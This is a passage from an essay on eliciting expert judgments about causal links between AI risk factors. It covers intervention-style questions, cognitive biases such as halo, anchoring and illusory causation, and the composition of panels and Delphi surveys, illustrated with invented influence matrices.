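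| What links incidents and laws | P(law) if someone prevented all incidents | P(incident) if someone blocked the law |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents lead to laws | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Laws lead to incidents | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Progress in AI raises both | 0.39 | 0.30 |

In the first row, preventing incidents lowers the probability of a law from 0.39 to 0.30, and blocking the law leaves the probability of an incident at 0.30. The 0.20 in the second row is the probability of an incident if there is no law (0.12 / 0.61). In the third row, neither intervention changes the probability of the other event.

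Roponen and Salo say that their multipliers also cover links that are not causal. Their example is a building with a heat alarm and a smoke alarm. Each alarm makes the other more probable because a fire sets off both, but neither sets off the other. This works for forecasting, since someone who hears one alarm should expect the other. Because the multiplier is the same in both directions, the experts need to judge each pair only once. With 34 events that either happen or don't, they would give 561 multipliers instead of 1,122, plus a probability for each event. But a team that wants to find drivers needs to know whether one event influences the other, and in which direction, and these multipliers don't show that.

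Adding dates to the question solves part of the problem. A multiplier doesn't show which event comes first, and Roponen and Salo point out that B may happen after A within the period. A team could ask about incidents before 2028 and laws after 2028. Those laws couldn't then have caused those incidents, unless developers had acted in anticipation of the laws. Progress in AI could still have caused both.

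The panel can miss all this because of the wording. Lyly labels +3 as meaning that one outcome "strongly increases the probability" of another, which most people would read as a causal claim. An expert may choose +3 because she believes incidents cause laws, but the calculation uses only the multiplier.

### What experiments on question format found

*Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field* (Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, 2004) compared asking participants to judge every pair of factors with asking them to draw a map of their causal beliefs freehand. The pairwise method produced more elaborate maps, but participants found it harder, less engaging and less representative. The comparison doesn't show which maps were more accurate, because an elaborate map may simply contain more mistakes.

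To measure accuracy, researchers need a system whose causes they know. *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure* (Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues, 2025) used household objects such as lamps and bicycles. One group answered an intervention question about each pair of parts, for example whether the bulb of a desk lamp would still give light if someone removed the outlet. The other group drew arrows between the parts on a screen. The researchers compared both groups' answers with a model of how each object works, which they had agreed on and checked against expert sources. The hit rate is the share of real links that a person reported, and the false alarm rate is the share of absent links that a person reported.

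| | Intervention questions | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (4 kinds of light, 4–6 parts): hit rate | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| False alarm rate | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Links reported per object | 6.96 | 4.69 |
| Experiment 2 (10 objects, 5–12 parts): hit rate | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| False alarm rate | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Links reported per object | 21.82 | 8.40 |

People identified more real links when they answered intervention questions than when they drew the links, but they also reported more false ones. To check whether they were better at telling real links from false ones or just said yes more often, Tatlidil and colleagues calculated d′, which is 0 when someone can't tell the two apart and rises as they get better at it. In the first experiment, which recruited 226 people, d′ was 2.14 for intervention questions and 1.46 for drawing. In the second, which recruited 255, it was 0.92 for intervention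 questions and 0.67 for drawing, and the advantage of the questions was statistically significant for only three of the ten objects. The researchers suspect that the questions helped mainly by making people consider every pair, including links they would otherwise have overlooked.

A higher d′ is not enough reason to choose intervention questions for an influence matrix, where most cells should be empty. If 20% of the 1,122 cells for 34 factors (about 224) contain a real effect, and the experts do as well as the people in the second experiment, they would find about 121 real links and report about 206 false ones with intervention questions. With drawing, they would find about 65 real links and report about 81 false ones. The experts would therefore find nearly twice as many real links with intervention questions, but 63% of the reported links would be false, compared with 55% for drawing.

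AI experts might do better than these participants because they know their subject, or worse because the links between AI risk factors are much less certain than those between the parts of a lamp. Tatlidil and colleagues told people to count indirect effects and then removed the shortcuts themselves, assuming that no part affects another both directly and through a third. Racing may well affect incidents both ways, so an AI team can't remove the shortcuts afterwards and has to ask the experts to leave them out.

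Small changes in wording matter too. In *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, Shou and Smithson (2015) gave 73 American adults invented data on whether a protein turned a gene on or off. Each participant answered three questions about the same data: how likely it was that the change in the gene was due to the protein, how strong the relationship was, and how many of 100 new DNA strands would change if exposed to the protein.

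Answers to the strength question were slightly higher than the predictions, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and varied less between people. People were also less sure of their predictions, giving wider ranges around them. However, everyone answered the questions in the same order, and the prediction question asked for a count instead of a rating. Either could explain part of the difference.

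A second study with 100 people removed both problems by giving each person only one question in a common format. People who reasoned backwards, from the changed gene to the protein, still gave higher ratings than people who reasoned forwards, from the protein to its effect, and they agreed with one another more. For an AI panel, the backward question would be "How far was this law due to the incident?" and the forward one "If there were an incident, how likely would a law be?" The gap was small, but mixing the two forms in one matrix adds a difference unrelated to AI.

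In a third study, Shou and Smithson left out the statement that the gene had been exposed to the protein before it changed. The ratings fell somewhat and varied more. People who thought the exposure more likely gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.48). They had used their own assumptions in place of the missing information. Experts can do the same when they read "incidents affect regulation" without dates or an order of events.

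### A format for an AI panel

An AI panel that wants to identify drivers should ask intervention questions with a signed answer. None of the experiments tested this format on AI experts, so the choice rests on the reasoning about direction and on the results with household objects. The question about racing and incidents could run like this:

"Suppose that from January 2027, pressure from investors made the leading developers halve their usual testing time for new models, and every other factor on this list stayed as it is now. By December 2028, would the number of serious incidents be higher, lower, or about the same?"

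An expert who answers "more" or "fewer" then rates the effect as weak, moderate or strong, defined in the questionnaire as, for example, a change of up to 10%, 10–50%, or over 50%. The expert can also answer "both ways" or "don't know". Finally, the expert writes down how the effect would come about. If the answer is "they would train more capable models", the effect runs through capability and belongs in other cells. Asking for this explanation should also prevent some of the false alarms that a long list of yes-or-no questions produces, because an expert who can't give one may reconsider.

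The format is slower than a 0 to 3 scale on its own. Tatlidil and colleagues suggest grouping the questions by cause, so that people imagine each change once and then consider its possible effects. This saves reading time, but a general impression of the cause may influence all the answers about its effects. Lyly's students took about 100 minutes on average to answer 82 questions. At that pace, the 132 questions for 12 factors would take a little under three hours, and 34 factors would take about 23 hours, which few AI experts will give to a study.

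A team with a long list can merge factors or divide the questions among the experts. If each of 30 experts answers a third of the 1,122 questions, each answers 374, and every cell gets 10 ratings instead of 30. The team can also have the experts sketch a map first, then ask them only about the links that at least one of them drew. This is much less tiring, but the panel would never consider links that everyone overlooked.

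Probabilities are worth the extra effort in the few cells that determine the ranking, as long as the team asks for them under an intervention. For incidents and laws, the experts would estimate the probability of a law if a serious incident happened, and again if someone prevented every incident. They would then estimate the probability of an incident if the law passed, and again if someone blocked it. Each pair of factors would need four estimates instead of the one needed for a symmetric multiplier, so a panel could do this for perhaps ten or twenty pairs.

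## How individual experts misjudge cause and effect

Experts may misjudge a causal link even when the question is clear. Psychologists have studied such errors for a century, mostly in students and volunteers and sometimes in professionals such as clinicians and lawyers. Hardly any of these studies used influence matrices, so the effect of each error on a matrix has to be inferred from experiments on other tasks.

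### The halo effect

An expert who sees racing as the main danger in AI may give it a high rating in every cell of its row, including for effects she has never thought about. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a general impression of something influences each separate rating of it. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after studying how army officers rated their men. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated 0.51 with ratings of physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Physique and intelligence are unlikely to be that closely related, so part of the pattern probably came from the judge.

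Thorndike's correlations can't prove this, because good qualities may really go together. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) tested it by changing the general impression and keeping everything else the same. Each of 118 students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian with a strong accent. He was warm and respectful in one and cold and distrustful in the other. On an 8-point scale, students liked the warm lecturer more (5.48 against 3.18). Most of those who saw the warm version found his looks appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent followed a similar pattern. Another 34 students watched the films without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost equally in both, so visible differences between the films don't explain the result.

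The students were unaware of this effect. Most of those asked said that their liking for the lecturer had not affected their ratings. Those who had seen the cold version thought instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking AI experts whether their general view of racing influenced their answers would therefore not reliably show whether it did.

There is some evidence of a similar pattern among AI experts. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academics who work on AI to rate possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs, for risk and usefulness. Those who saw more risk on average saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.295. The correlation was −0.639 among 1,100 members of the German public, so the two judgments were less closely linked among the experts. This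 may not be a halo effect, since a person can have good reasons to think AI both dangerous and of little use. The participants also weren't asked how one factor affects another.

Running a pilot to find and exclude experts who are prone to halos may not work. In the laboratory study *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992), the halo in a person's ratings was a poor guide to the halo in their ratings of different behaviour (a stability of about 0.20, where 1 would mean a fixed trait). An expert who shows no halo on a pilot topic may show one on AI, so a research team has to check the actual ratings for halos.

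### Checking a matrix for a halo

The psychologist David Kenny's social relations model offers a way to look. He designed it for groups in which everyone rates everyone else, known as a round robin. An influence matrix has the same shape, including the empty diagonal. The model splits each rating into four parts:

rating = average of all ratings + row effect of the cause + column effect of the effect + remainder

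A factor's row effect is how much higher or lower the expert rates its influence on other factors in general. Its column effect is the same measure for other factors' influence on it. The remainder is specific to the pair of factors.

Subtracting the overall average from a row's average would not quite give the row effect, because of the diagonal. Incidents, for example, has the highest column in the invented matrix. Every other row includes a cell from that column, but the row for incidents doesn't, which makes its average slightly too low by comparison. Kenny's formula corrects for this. With n factors, R for a factor's row average, C for its column average and M for the average of all the ratings,

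row effect = [(n − 1)² / (n(n − 2))] × R + [(n − 1) / (n(n − 2))] × C − [(n − 1) / (n − 2)] × M

Swapping R and C in the same formula gives the column effect. For five factors, the three multipliers are 16/15, 4/15 and 4/3. Suppose the invented matrix holds one expert's answers. Their average is 1.5, and racing has a row average of 2 and a column average of 1.25. Its row effect is therefore (16/15 × 2) + (4/15 × 1.25) − (4/3 × 1.5) = 0.47.

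| Factor | Row average | Column average | Row effect | Column effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 2.00 | 1.25 | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Capability | 1.75 | 1.25 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Safety spending | 0.75 | 1.75 | −0.73 | +0.07 |
| Regulation | 1.50 | 1.25 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| Incidents | 1.50 | 2.00 | +0.13 | +0.53 |

For racing's effect on capability, the average and the two effects add up to 1.5 + 0.47 − 0.20 = 1.77. The expert gave a 3, so the remainder is 1.23. She thinks racing affects capability much more than her general view of either factor would suggest.

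An expert with a strong halo would have small remainders, because she would rate the factor and hardly consider the pair. The squared differences between the ratings and 1.5 add up to 17. The squared sums of each pair's row and column effects add up to 5.07, so rows and columns explain about 30% of the variation (5.07 / 17).

Ratings with no pattern would still score above 0%, because some rows and columns average higher than others by chance. Twenty ratings have 19 degrees of freedom, meaning that 19 of them can vary freely once the average is fixed. Row effects use four of these and column effects another four, so ratings with no pattern would score about 8/19, or 42%, on average. The invented matrix scores below that, so it shows no sign of a halo. An expert who gave each factor one number and repeated it across its row would score 100%.

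Five factors are too few for a sensitive test, because chance could easily produce a share from about 25% to 60%. With twelve factors, the expected share from unpatterned ratings falls to 22/131, or 17%, and chance moves it only a few points either way, so a share of 40% would stand out. The team should also run the check on each expert's own matrix. If one expert has a halo around racing and another around regulation, averaging their ratings would obscure both halos.

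A high share would still not prove a halo. Racing may get high ratings along its whole row because it really is a main driver. Researchers who study employee ratings face the same problem, since a good worker may be good at most things. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) concludes that real and illusory halos are so hard to separate that applied researchers should stop using halo indices as measures. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, viewers rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly people's qualities were actually correlated. Only extreme differences showed up reliably in the ratings. So two AI panels could produce similar shares even if the factors on their lists behave quite differently.

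A low share doesn't rule out a halo either. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, which reanalyses data from two earlier studies, supports the idea that an index can miss a real halo when the ratings are inaccurate in other ways. Careless answers scatter the numbers along a row, which lowers the share.

To tell a halo from a true driver, the team has to change how it collects the ratings. It can have half the experts work along the rows, rating all the effects of racing together, and the other half work down the columns, rating all the causes of incidents and then all the causes of regulation. Column raters see racing once per column, next to rival causes. If racing's row effect were 0.8 among row raters and 0.3 among column raters, much of its lead would come from the procedure. Working down columns might create a halo around the effect instead, so the team also needs to compare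 column effects between the two groups.

The other option is to give different raters different cells. With twelve factors, eleven groups of experts could each rate one cell from every row, so each group would rate twelve cells. An expert's overall impression of a factor such as racing could then affect only one cell in its row. If a row effect were still high, it would be either real or the result of an impression that the experts share, which is quite possible because AI experts read many of the same papers. The design also needs many people, since five ratings per cell would take 55 experts. Both options are based on reasoning about how halos arise, not on experiments with influence matrices.

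### Anchoring on an early number

People who have just seen a number tend to make estimates that are too close to it, an error called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65. A 55-point difference in a meaningless number moved the median answer by 20 points, or 36% as much.

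Irrelevant numbers can sway professionals' judgments too. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals read a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice loaded to show a total of 3 or 9. Those who rolled a 3 chose an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled a 9 chose about eight months.

The first score an expert enters in a matrix may anchor her later ones. If she starts with racing's effect on capability and gives it a 3, her next few answers may stay too close to 3. A colleague who starts with safety spending's effect on racing and gives it a 0 may score the next few links too low. Their matrices would then differ even if they agreed about AI. The team running the study can show each expert the causes in a different random order, which doesn't remove the error but stops it from favouring the same factor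 every time. It can also begin with two practice links, one obviously weak and one obviously strong, so that nobody starts from a single number.

A draft matrix is a stronger anchor because it puts a number in every cell. To save the experts' time, a team may fill in a draft from the literature or with a language model and ask the experts to correct it. They will probably change the cells that look clearly wrong and leave the rest, so the final matrix will overstate their agreement. A team can measure the draft's influence by giving different experts two versions that differ in ten cells, with a 1 in one version and a 3 in the other. If the experts' final averages for those cells are 1.6 and 2.4, the 0.8-point difference is 40% of the 2-point difference between the drafts.

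The simplest remedy is to collect the experts' own ratings before they see any draft. If they must start from a draft, the team can ask them for a reason why each number might be wrong. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) had car mechanics and dealers value a used car after hearing a high or a low price for it. Asking them for arguments against that price narrowed the gap between the high-price and low-price groups but did not close it. Other panellists' answers can also act as anchors, depending on how the team runs the panel.

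### Coincidences that look like causes

When two things often happen together, people tend to conclude that one causes the other, even if they would have coincided just as often by chance. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review twenty years of their own experiments on this. In a typical one, people see the records of about 40 to 50 fictitious patients, one at a time, and learn whether each took a drug and whether each recovered. They then rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 (none) to 100 (total). If, say, 80% of patients recover whether or not they took the drug, the drug does nothing, but many people still rate it well above 0.

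The right comparison uses all four kinds of case. Suppose that someone reviews 50 months of AI development.

| | Serious incident that month | No serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer released a major model | 32 months | 8 months |
| No major release | 8 months | 2 months |

The difference in probability, usually written Δp, is

Δp = 32 / (32 + 8) − 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

In these invented records, incidents were just as common in months without a release. An expert who followed the news would remember 32 months with both a release and an incident and only 8 incidents without a release, and might well give the link a 3. But with a Δp of 0, the 32 coincidences are no evidence that releases cause harm. Releases could still be harmful, because months without one may have had other sources of incidents.

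Matute and colleagues found that the illusion of causality grows when the supposed cause or the outcome is frequent, and is strongest when both are. Several AI risk factors fit this pattern. Racing and rapid progress have been present almost continuously, and incident reports become more common as more people use AI. Ratings of the links between such factors are therefore the most likely to be too high.

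Taking part in events doesn't seem to affect the illusion much. In one of the team's experiments, some people decided which patients got the drug while others only watched the same sequence of cases, and both groups overrated the drug to a similar extent. An outside observer of the AI race may therefore be no less prone to the illusion than someone who works at a leading developer. But the participants were judging invented drugs that nobody knew anything about. An AI expert knows a good deal about how releases could lead to incidents, and that knowledge may protect her from the illusion or only make a coincidence more convincing.

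People can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a real effect. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews an experiment in which many participants thought an effect was only a quarter of its true size. Together, the two errors would push the scores in a matrix towards the middle, with 1s where there should be 0s and 2s where there should be 3s. The factors' row totals would then be closer together than they should be, and small scoring errors could change the ranking.

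Evidence supports some remedies for the illusion. People judge a useless drug more accurately when researchers tell them to give it to about half the patients and compare, and also when they see more patients who didn't take it. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* reports that a little teaching helped undergraduates. Similarly, before an expert on an AI panel rates a link between two common factors, the panel could ask her for cases where the cause was absent or weak, and what happened then. If she can't think of any, "don't know" may be the right answer.

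### Forgetting the other causes

Most effects have several possible causes, and people who predict an effect from one cause tend to forget the rest. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2010) tested 265 mental health practitioners, most of them doctors. One group predicted how likely a patient with depression was to be lethargic. The other group diagnosed, judging how likely a lethargic patient was to have depression. The next day, each group answered its question again after being told that the patient had no other condition that could cause lethargy.

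That information should lower the prediction, because lethargy can also come from other illnesses. It should raise the diagnosis, because depression is the only explanation left. The practitioners raised their diagnoses but left their predictions almost unchanged. Brown University students showed the same pattern in two further experiments, one about people's goals and one about causes that pass something on, such as a mother passing her drug addiction to her baby.

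| | Prediction, other causes possible | Prediction, other causes ruled out | Diagnosis, other causes possible | Diagnosis, other causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners (scale 1–10) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Students, goals (0–100) | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| Students, transmission (0–100) | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

Fernbach and his co-authors think that people predict an effect by picturing how the given cause would produce it, and that they picture only one or two ways. Diagnosis, in their view, makes people compare explanations. The researchers accept that the wording may have contributed to the result, since some people could have taken the prediction question to be asking only about lethargy caused by depression, but they think this is unlikely.

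Influence ratings are predictions, so an AI panel should expect the error, and this is one of the few that researchers have shown in practising professionals. Its effect on a rating is not obvious. Take again the expert who puts the probability of a new AI law at 0.6 after a serious incident and 0.3 without one, so that the incident adds 0.30. Suppose the other pressures for a law work independently of the incident. If q is the probability that the incident by itself would lead to a law, then

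1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − q) = 0.6, which gives q = 0.43

An expert who considers only the incident as a cause would put the probability of a law at 0.43 with an incident, which is too low, and at 0 without one, which is much further off. She would therefore overrate the link, estimating that the incident adds 0.43 instead of 0.30. Fernbach and his co-authors didn't ask for predictions with the cause absent, so this conclusion goes beyond their data.

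Other research points the same way. Ambuehl and colleagues report that people's ratings of causal strength often follow this q more closely than they follow the difference in probability. In general,

q = Δp / (1 − probability of the effect without the cause)

When the effect is already common, q can be much larger than the difference in probability. If serious incidents happen in 80% of months anyway and more racing would raise that to 90%, the difference is 0.10 but q is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. An expert asked "how strongly" might give a 2 or a 3 for a change that adds little. In a matrix, this would inflate the whole column for any effect that is already common, as incidents may be.

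Asking experts how likely the effect is with and without the cause avoids much of this, especially if both questions include the words "for any reason". Fernbach and his co-authors suggest that a diagnostic question could help people think of alternatives. An AI panel might ask "What else could have led to this law?" before it asks to what extent incidents lead to laws. The panel should not score the answer, since Shou and Smithson found that people who reason backwards from the effect give higher ratings. Working down the columns may also help, because experts then consider the rival causes of each effect one after another.

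### Overrating one's grasp of a mechanism

Before rating a causal link, an expert has to believe that she knows how it works. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write a step-by-step explanation and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower because many people found that they couldn't fill in the steps. This overconfidence, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth, was stronger for devices and natural phenomena than for facts or procedures, where people judge their own knowledge more accurately.

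Most of those participants were students. *The Curse of Expertise* (Matthew Fisher and Keil, 2016) found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied. They had forgotten more of the detail than they realised. The study did not test working specialists, but it gives no reason to think that knowing a field removes the illusion.

Many causal links between AI risk factors are easy to name but hard to explain. Most experts would agree that racing weakens safety work, but explaining how requires saying who in a company cuts which tests, under what pressure, and why nobody stops them. A matrix of ratings doesn't show whether a 3 comes from an expert who can describe these steps or from one who has often heard the claim. An expert who rates every cell confidently, never answers "don't know", and gives vague explanations may be overestimating how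 well they understand the links.

Asking experts to write down how an effect would come about can therefore change their judgments as well as separate direct effects from indirect ones. It's best to ask for the explanation before the rating, or to let experts change the rating after explaining. How much would change is uncertain. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, reported that people who had to explain how a policy worked became less sure that they understood it and took more moderate positions. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments with larger samples. Their participants also reported understanding less after explaining, but did not become more moderate. An AI panel should therefore expect explanations to lower experts' confidence but perhaps leave their ratings unchanged, which is a reason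 to record confidence separately.

### Counting indirect effects as direct

Experiments suggest why experts may count indirect effects even when asked only for direct ones. Ambuehl and colleagues describe work by Fernbach and Sloman (2009) in which participants changed variables and watched what happened to learn how they were connected. When changing X affected both Y and Z, participants tended to conclude that X acted directly on each. If X actually affected Z only through Y, they added a direct link from X to Z that didn't exist. A later experiment by economists found the same error. People seem to judge one link at a time from the latest change, without checking whether a link they already found explains it.

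People also have trouble holding other factors constant. In an experiment by the psychologist Bob Rehder, also covered in the review by Ambuehl and colleagues, participants learned that three things formed a causal chain, in which the first affected the last only through the middle one. He then told them the state of the middle one, so the first could no longer make any difference to the last. They still thought the last was more likely when the first was present. Influence questions that include the instruction "every other factor stayed as it is now" require the same step, so experts may follow it only in part.

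Experts may also have good reasons for an answer that looks like an error. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of jogging, which improves fitness and reduces weight. If jogging is the only link between the two, then once you know how much a person jogs, their fitness tells you nothing more about their weight. But people know that cycling also affects both, so they see a connection that the simple model leaves out. Similarly, an expert who thinks that racing causes incidents even at a fixed level of capability may be thinking of rushed testing, which is a real direct effect if testing isn't on the list of risk factors.

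Neighbouring links can also affect a rating. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues) cites a study in which people rated the same link as stronger when it was part of a chain than when it stood alone. An expert who has just rated racing's effect on capability might therefore rate capability's effect on incidents higher than they would have on its own. The paper also reanalyses the answers of 48 undergraduates who learned that two independent causes produced the same effect. The students wrongly thought each cause more likely when the other was present. An AI expert who knows that both racing and weak regulation can lead to incidents might likewise assume, for no other reason, that the two are linked.

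A single mistake of this kind can change the ranking. In the invented matrix, racing has the highest row total, 8, and capability comes next with 7. If racing actually affected incidents only through capability, the correct entry for that effect would be 0 instead of 2. Racing's total would then fall to 6, and capability would become the main driver.

The team can look for the error by finding chains of strong links and checking the shortcut across each one, meaning the direct link from the first factor to the last. The invented matrix has two chains in which both links score 3. In the first, racing drives capability, which drives incidents, and the shortcut from racing to incidents scores 2. In the second, capability drives incidents, which drive regulation, and the shortcut from capability to regulation scores 1. The shortcuts average 1.5, the same as the whole matrix, so they give no sign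 of double counting. If the shortcuts in a larger matrix scored clearly higher than the other cells, the team should ask about them again.

When it does so, it should draw the chain for the expert. In an experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues, people chose between two causal models using diagrams, descriptions and data. About two thirds consistently picked the right model when the choice depended on seeing that fixing the middle variable of a chain blocks the influence of the first. The participants had large amounts of data, which an AI panel lacks, but the result suggests that many people can follow the logic when they see the whole chain at once. For racing and incidents, the expert would see the arrows through capability and then decide whether a direct arrow is also needed.

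### Misreading feedback and delay

Beyond these errors about single links, links that form loops or take years to work cause further trouble. John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this with a game about supplying beer. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next one up the line, and deliveries take weeks. Early in the game, customers' orders double from four to eight cases a week and then stay at eight.

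Players usually order more when their stock runs low, forget how much is already on its way, and end up with far too much. Their orders then swing up and down for the rest of the game. The teams' costs averaged about $2,000, ten times what good play would have cost. Afterwards many players blamed the swings on changes in customer demand, but their own ordering had caused them. The players included business executives as well as students, so management experience did not protect people from the error.

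In AI policy, incidents and regulation also affect each other with delays, so pressure for rules could rise and fall without any outside cause. An expert who saw these swings might attribute them to an outside factor, such as changes of government, and rate its influence on the other factors highly if it were on the list. She would also have little reason to raise her ratings of the links between incidents and regulation that produced the swings.

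People also misjudge things that build up over time. Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, asked MIT graduate students how emissions would have to change for the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to stop rising. Most thought it could level off while emissions stayed above the amount nature removes, which is like expecting a bath to stop filling while the tap runs faster than the drain. AI capability builds up in a similar way. If racing slows, capability grows more slowly but doesn't fall, and incidents may keep increasing. An expert who expects incidents to drop as soon as racing slows will underestimate its effect when they don't.

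Putting dates in the question helps somewhat. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, people learn causal structure better when they know the order of events or how long they took. Economists handle loops by giving each variable a date, so that income this year affects spending next year, which affects income the year after. A panel can do the same by rating each link twice, once for effects within one year and once for effects within five. With twelve factors that means 264 questions instead of 132, so it makes sense to ask twice only about links that form a loop or that the experts expect to be slow. For example, regulation's effect on incidents, rated 1 in the invented matrix, might be 0 in the first year, while companies are still adapting to the rules, and 2 after five years.

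## Choosing the panel and combining its ratings

Averaging several experts' ratings cancels errors that differ between experts. If one expert overrates racing and another underrates it, their average may be about right. Averaging does not remove errors that the experts share, however large the panel is. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, point out that when most judgments are too high, their average will also tend to be too high, and the apparent agreement can make the group more confident in that average.

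### Who should sit on the panel

A formula from survey statistics puts a number on the cost of shared errors. If k experts make errors with an average correlation of r, their average is worth as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

experts whose errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of AI models, but it works for people too. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, thirty experts are worth about three independent ones, and no number of experts could be worth more than 1 / 0.3 = 3.3. At 0.1, twelve experts are worth nearly six. A small mixed panel can therefore beat a large one whose members think alike. These correlations come from forecasts, and AI experts who read the same papers and remember the same few incidents may share more of their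 errors.

Most links between AI risk factors span more than one field. To rate the effect of regulation on safety spending, an expert needs to know how agencies enforce rules and how AI companies set their budgets. A lawyer may know the first and an engineer the second, while an economist may know how firms in other industries responded to similar rules. A team can check that at least two or three panellists know each factor on its list from their own work.

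Experts from different professions don't necessarily hold different opinions. People who think AI poses little danger rarely make a career of studying its dangers, so a team that recruits only from AI safety organisations will get engineers, lawyers and economists who already agree that AI is dangerous. Recruiting through contacts and referrals is easy, but it makes this worse. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021) ran a Delphi survey on COVID-19 and European football with 110 experts. They used their own contacts for the first interviews and asked the people they interviewed to name others. In *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, they recommend using contacts because it is fast and gets a high response rate, but they warn that people in a close network may think alike.

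They also asked the panellists about their optimism and mood, to take these into account when interpreting the answers. Before any rating, an AI team could ask each expert how likely she thinks a catastrophe from AI is. It could then calculate separate rankings of the drivers for the more worried and less worried halves of the panel. If racing comes first in only one half, the team should tell readers.

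Experts' hopes can also affect their judgments. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants gave desirable futures higher probabilities than neutral ones, and undesirable futures lower probabilities. An expert who has spent years arguing for regulation may overrate its effects for the same reason, although the paper studied probabilities of events, not influence ratings.

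### Whether experts should rate only the links they know

Letting experts skip unfamiliar links removes guesses that would otherwise look like judgments. In the MIT Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, one of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale had no entry for that kind of harm, so experts were told to adapt the entry for human and civil rights. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than any view of the risk. In an influence matrix, a 1 or a 2 from an expert who had to answer may also reflect uncertainty more than a view of the link.

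Skipping also causes a problem, because different people then rate different rows. Suppose specialists in competition rate the row for racing and specialists in law rate the row for regulation. If the competition specialists simply use numbers that are 0.4 higher on average, then with twelve factors the row total for racing rises by 11 × 0.4 = 4.4 points just because of who rated it. Specialists may well use higher numbers for their own subject, since many chose it because they thought it important.

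A team can reduce this problem by having everyone rate the same 20 or so links, taken from all parts of the matrix, and letting experts choose among the rest. The shared links show whether one group gives higher ratings than another. The team can then subtract the difference as a rough correction and see whether the ranking changes. It should also ask experts how well they know each link they rate. If an outsider rates a link low and a specialist rates it high, the gap could come from the outsider's ignorance or the specialist's enthusiasm.

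### Groupthink and other failures of discussion

Panel members influence one another once they start talking. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in 1971 to explain how capable groups make disastrous decisions. In his account, members come to care more about staying united than about being right, stop testing their views and grow overconfident. The usual examples are the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

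Janis worked mainly from histories of failures. These leave out close-knit groups that decided well, so they can't show that cohesion caused the mistakes. Later laboratory tests supported only parts of his theory. Groups tended to discuss fewer options when their leader announced a preference early, but cohesion, which Janis thought central, had no consistent effect. Whoever runs an AI risk panel should therefore avoid telling the experts what result they expect.

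Bolger and colleagues list further problems that don't depend on cohesion. Groups often follow the most dominant or dogmatic member instead of the best informed. Some members leave the work to others. Members also tend to discuss what they all know and leave out what only one of them knows. This last habit would be harmful on an AI panel. An engineer may be the only member who has seen a company shorten its safety tests before a release, but the panel may discuss only a public incident that everyone has read about.

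### Conformity in a Delphi, and what it does to accuracy

A Delphi survey avoids dominant speakers because the panellists are anonymous and never meet. Between rounds they see a summary, which may give only the median rating or also the reasons people gave. The ratings usually move closer together from round to round.

They can do so for good reasons. Saeri and colleagues argue that the rounds remove artificial disagreement, such as when two experts understood a definition differently, and let experts learn from each other's arguments. But people also move towards a majority simply because it is the majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a group of actors gave an obviously wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines, and the one real participant went along with them about a third of the time. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*,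 call this danger the bandwagon effect. They also describe the opposite error, belief perseverance, in which experts keep their first answer despite good reasons to change it.

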